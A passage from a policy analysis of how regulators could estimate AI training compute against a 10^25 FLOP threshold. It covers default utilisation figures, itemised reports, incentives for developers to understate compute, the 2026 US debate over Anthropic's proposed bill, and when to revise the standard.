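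The regulator should be more careful about the high figure than the low one. If the high figure is too low, a model escapes the rules and its developer has no reason to complain, whereas a developer that faces duties it should not have because the low figure is too high will probably object. The regulator should also use the 8-bit peak for the high figure unless the developer documents that it trained in 16-bit. This would raise the first developer's high figure to 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still below the threshold.

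### Estimates and itemised reports

Developers that have to measure may not have to measure every phase. Suppose the second developer used 6 million of its 8 million hours for pre-training and 2 million to generate training text, and that generation plausibly runs at 5–30% of peak. If pre-training ran at 36% of peak, as measured from its logs, that phase took 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Generation, which has not been measured, adds at most 2.1 × 10^24, so the total cannot exceed 9.8 × 10^24 and the model is below the threshold.

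This only works if the developer reports each phase separately. Casper and colleagues want developers to submit an itemised report that regulators can audit. For each activity, such as curating data or fine-tuning, developers would state the purpose, show the calculation and give the resulting compute and cost. They would also justify every estimate and exemption, such as exemptions for open resources or for work that only reduces risk. Casper and colleagues compare the report to the records that companies file with financial regulators, and expect that having to write it would make developers more careful.

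They would allow estimates only where a developer cannot practically obtain precise information. Their example is a developer that queries another company's closed model and does not know how much compute the answers took. By contrast, large developers normally track utilisation on their own chips. Read strictly, this principle would limit defaults to purchased work and to phases without logs. However, they also suggest that regulators or standards bodies publish guidance on estimation methods and tolerable errors, which could include a test with two published utilisation figures.

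Casper and colleagues concede that rigorous accounting creates work for developers and that reports may expose sensitive information. The two-figure test limits both problems. In the example of 100 runs, 76 developers would report only chips and hours.

### Four possible rules

A regulator could also choose a simpler rule. It could apply one default to everyone, set a default for each category, or measure every run. Or it could set a deliberately high default and let developers rebut it with their own data, as the EU does with its border levy.

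The table compares these rules for the same 100 runs. It assumes that true utilisation is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 20% and 60%, whatever the size of the run, and that categories would narrow this range to the equivalent of 30–50%. The error is the estimate divided by the true compute.

| Rule | Error for one run | Models on the wrong side of 10^25 FLOP | Runs measured | What developers disclose | Who gains |
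|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default of 40% | 0.67 to 2 | 6 | None | Chips and hours | Developers above 40% |
| Defaults by category | 0.8 to 1.33 | 3 | None | Also the type of run | The most efficient in each category |
| Default of 60%, open to rebuttal | 1 to 3 without rebuttal | 0 if all who benefit rebut, 12 if none do | 12 | Utilisation, if they rebut | Developers that can document low utilisation cheaply |
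| Measurement for everyone | Measurement error only | 0 before measurement error | 100 | Utilisation for every run | Developers that a default would overcount |

The table leaves out the runs a regulator must measure to set the defaults. It also makes measurement look more accurate than it is. If every measured figure were 10% too high or 10% too low, about two of the 100 models would still be misclassified. Defaults by category would then be almost as accurate as measurement, but only if the regulator could find categories that narrow. There is too little public data on utilisation to do that today.

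This comparison assumes that documenting and checking a run's utilisation costs the developer $200,000, an invented figure because nobody has published a reliable one. Measuring everyone would cost developers $20 million, or more than $3 million for each of the six mistakes that a single default would have caused. Using the high default would avoid the same mistakes for $2.4 million, or about $400,000 each. The regulator's work would fall in a similar proportion, since it would review 12 sets of logs instead of 100.

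The two-figure test requires 24 measurements, twice as many as the high default, because it also covers developers whose models turn out to be above the threshold. Chip-hours alone determine who has to measure, so the 24 measured runs include both efficient and inefficient developers, and the regulator can use them to update its default. The 12 rebuttals under the high default are less useful for this because they all come from developers with low utilisation for the chip-hours they used.

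### What developers do under a default

Letting developers replace a fixed default with their own figures corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates, because an efficient developer has no reason to come forward. If measuring is free and every developer wants the lowest possible count, the utilisation that the regulator ends up using is

counted utilisation = the smaller of u and u0

where u is the true utilisation and u0 the default. Three developers with equal chip-hours at 20%, 40% and 60% would count as 20%, 40% and 40% under a default of 40%. Their average appears to be 33% instead of 40%, so the regulator misses a sixth of their total compute. Voluntary measurement has made the estimate of the total worse, since the default alone would have got it exactly right.

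With a default of 60%, the three count as 20%, 40% and 60%, and the total is correct. A developer that submits nothing no longer causes a problem, because the regulator already assumes the highest plausible figure for its compute. In practice, only developers whose duties would change will submit data, so the total will be too high, but the decisions about the threshold will be right.

A high default also lets auditors concentrate on ways of making utilisation look lower than it was, because every developer that rebuts the default claims low utilisation. One way is to deduct the same idle time twice. Say a cluster ran for 8 million H100-hours, including 0.8 million in which faults had halted it, and average utilisation over all 8 million was 36%. The run took 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer leaves the halts out of the hours but keeps the 36%, both figures look right separately, but the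 reported total falls to 7.2 million hours and 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model appears to be below the threshold.

Categories also give developers an incentive to mislabel hours. If the default utilisation is 40% for pre-training and 20% for generating text, moving a million H100-hours from the first category to the second lowers the estimate by 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The regulator would need job records to notice. It could avoid the problem by using the higher default for any hours that the developer cannot show belong in the lower category.

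### What a high default costs small developers

Only developers whose models are below the threshold pay for a rebuttal. A developer with 5 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation has used 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a default of 40%, it would have been below the threshold without having to do anything. Under a default of 60%, its estimate is 1.07 × 10^25, and it has to document its utilisation or accept the duties. A developer with the same hours at 60% utilisation is above the threshold and pays nothing for measurement, although it has to meet the duties.

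At $2 per H100-hour, those 5 million hours cost $10 million, so a $200,000 rebuttal would add 2%. That is tolerable, but the cost of a rebuttal is largely fixed, and a small company may not have anyone who knows how to prepare the evidence. Without a rebuttal, it faces a lower threshold than lawmakers intended. The 60% default moves the threshold from 10^25 to 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a developer at 40% utilisation, and to 3.3 × 10^24 for one at 20%. Small companies may well have low utilisation, because they have fewer engineers to improve it.

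The regulator can lower this cost by accepting simple evidence from small developers, such as aggregated logs and the cloud provider's record of hours. It could also pay for the measurements, which would cost $2.4 million for the 12 rebuttals in the example. That is probably worth spending to avoid the political damage of appearing to regulate start-ups by formula.

### The American dispute over 10^25 FLOP

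In late 2026, a public argument began in the United States over whether a compute threshold burdens small companies. Anthropic (2026), which develops the Claude models, had published its Advanced AI Framework that June. The framework proposed federal duties, including tests for catastrophic risks and independent evaluation, for developers that meet two conditions. They must train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, and they must have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion.

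In October, news leaked that Anthropic had given members of Congress a draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the company said the bill represented the proposals in its framework. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected within a day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he said some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

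Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November. That morning Anthropic's chief executive had published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for legislation based on five principles, including risk assessments and limits on the speed of AI development. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports Sacks's argument that smaller firms and independent developers would bear costs that richer companies can absorb more easily, so the rule could protect established companies from competition. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

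Sacks is right that a start-up can now afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation and $2 per H100-hour, such a run costs about $14 million in chip time, compared with $1.4 billion for 10^27. Supporters point to the financial condition, which would exempt a company with one $14 million training run and little revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats that the rules should apply only to companies that meet both conditions. In an earlier proposal for transparency rules, Anthropic said it wanted to spare start-ups and smaller developers whose models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

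EconoTimes does not mention the financial condition in its account of Sacks's remarks, and it is unclear whether the bill contains it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the condition to the framework and then lists what the bill would require of "covered developers" without defining the term. Sacks's objection has little force for today's small companies if the bill includes the condition, but he has a good case if it does not.

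The financial condition does not stop a fixed threshold from becoming outdated, which both sides expect to happen, for opposite reasons. Sacks expects the threshold to catch more and more ordinary companies. Anthropic's framework warns that dangerous models may one day take less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. It proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year.

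Other proposals in Congress take account of a developer's size. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) describes a House discussion draft from June with a threshold of 10^26 operations and annual revenue of $500 million. In July, two of the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Act's requirements vary with the size of the developer. None of these proposals has become law. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says that Amodei's latest principles were received coldly outside Anthropic. However, in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Stanton expects the prospects for legislation to change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

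A financial condition greatly reduces the number of companies that need to measure compute. A company that spends $1 billion on research could buy 500 million H100-hours at $2 each, and would pass 10^25 FLOP by using 1.4% of them in a single run at 40% utilisation. Its largest model will therefore rarely be close to the threshold. Small companies with models near the threshold would be exempt and could skip the calculation. That leaves companies with high AI revenue and fairly modest models of their own, and probably only a few of those would have to measure.

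Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for a model's development cost and its compute, either of which would trigger the rules. A developer that underestimates its compute can then still be covered because of its development cost, whereas under Anthropic's conditions an underestimate of compute is enough to escape the rules. But a rule with two independent triggers covers more companies, which is what Sacks objects to.

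### When to revise the standard

Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators revisit thresholds and accounting standards every three or six months. A fixed schedule is not enough for a default utilisation, because the changes that make it wrong can happen at any time.

The regulator needs to add a new chip to the table of peak speeds as soon as developers start to use it, but data on its utilisation will take months to arrive. Until then, the regulator can use a provisional range. If the new chip has 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, it would do as much work per hour at 16% utilisation as an H100 does at 40%. Developers would be unlikely to pay more for a chip that is no faster, so 16% is a sensible low figure for the two-figure test, and 60% can remain the high one.

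New number formats require a similar update. The regulator could ask developers to declare the format they use in each phase, and revise the standard once, say, a tenth of all declared chip-hours use a format that has no default. Waiting longer would be risky, because developers are likely to adopt a better format at about the same time.

A single default utilisation figure for whole training runs becomes too high as developers shift hours to reinforcement learning, which lowers average utilisation. A regulator that set a separate default for each phase would need to revise a figure only when utilisation within that phase changed, but it would have to check how developers label their hours by phase.

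### Sampling runs to recalibrate the default

The regulator also needs regular measurements to detect unannounced changes, such as gradual improvements in engineering. It should choose the runs to measure at random from all declared runs and not rely on volunteers or rebuttals, which come mostly from inefficient developers.

If utilisation varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of a random sample of 16 runs is typically within 2.5 points of the true average. If the category contains only 40 runs, the sample average is typically within about 2 points, because the sample includes 40% of the runs.

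Finding the low and high figures for the two-figure test takes more data than finding an average. A sample of 16 runs has only a 56% chance of including any of the most efficient 5%. The regulator would need 59 runs to raise that chance to 95%, which is more than some categories will have in a year. In a small category, it may be simplest to measure every run for the first year or two.

The two-figure test supplies much of this data, since every developer between 4.7 and 14.0 million hours has to measure. The regulator would only need to sample extra runs above and below that range. Large runs may differ systematically from small ones, so the regulator shouldn't simply pool them. In a category with one run of 90 million hours at 45% and ten runs of 1 million hours at 25%, utilisation weighted by hours is 43%, while the simple average is 27%. The weighted figure suits an estimate of total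 compute, but it would be far too high for the ten developers with small runs.

A developer that knows it is in the sample could try to lower the default by running its chips less efficiently. Reducing efficiency from 40% to 36% on a run of 8 million chip-hours would add 890,000 chip-hours and cost about $1.8 million, but would lower the average of 16 runs by only a quarter of a percentage point. The regulator can remove this incentive by drawing the sample after the runs have ended, as long as all developers in the category keep aggregated logs.

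### Runs that span two versions

If the standard is updated often, many training runs will begin under one version and end under another. A 90-day run that starts at a random time has about a 25% chance of spanning a revision with yearly updates, 49% with updates every six months and 99% with quarterly updates.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 6.7 million H100-hours, and halfway through the regulator raises the default from 40% to 45%. The old version gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the whole run, and the new one gives 1.07 × 10^25. Applying the old version to the first half and the new one to the second gives 1.01 × 10^25. The developer planned to stay below the threshold, but two of the three methods would put the run above it.

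If the standard is revised during a training run, it makes more sense to apply the version in force at the start to the whole run than to split the run at the revision date, because developers can then plan. Splitting the run at that date has no technical basis, since the revision improves the regulator's estimate of the chips' efficiency but doesn't change the efficiency itself. Splitting is the right method when the developer changes something partway through, such as the type of chip or the number format.

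If developers could keep using the old version indefinitely for runs already under way, they could start a very small run the day before an unfavourable revision and continue it for years. To prevent this, the regulator could let the old version expire after 12 months and count a run as started only once it has used, for example, 5% of its planned hours.

A developer may also train a finished model further, and under a cumulative definition the added compute counts towards the model's total. The simplest approach is to keep the FLOP already recorded and convert only the new hours with the current version of the standard. If the developer in the example later adds 400,000 hours at the 45% default, the model's recorded total rises by 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, from 9.5 × 10^24 to 1.02 × 10^25, which passes the threshold.

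If the regulator finds a mistake in the tables, such as the wrong peak speed for a chip, it should correct every estimate that used the wrong figure, including those for finished runs. If the correction puts a model above the threshold, the notification period should start on the day of the correction, because the developer could not have known earlier that the model was over.
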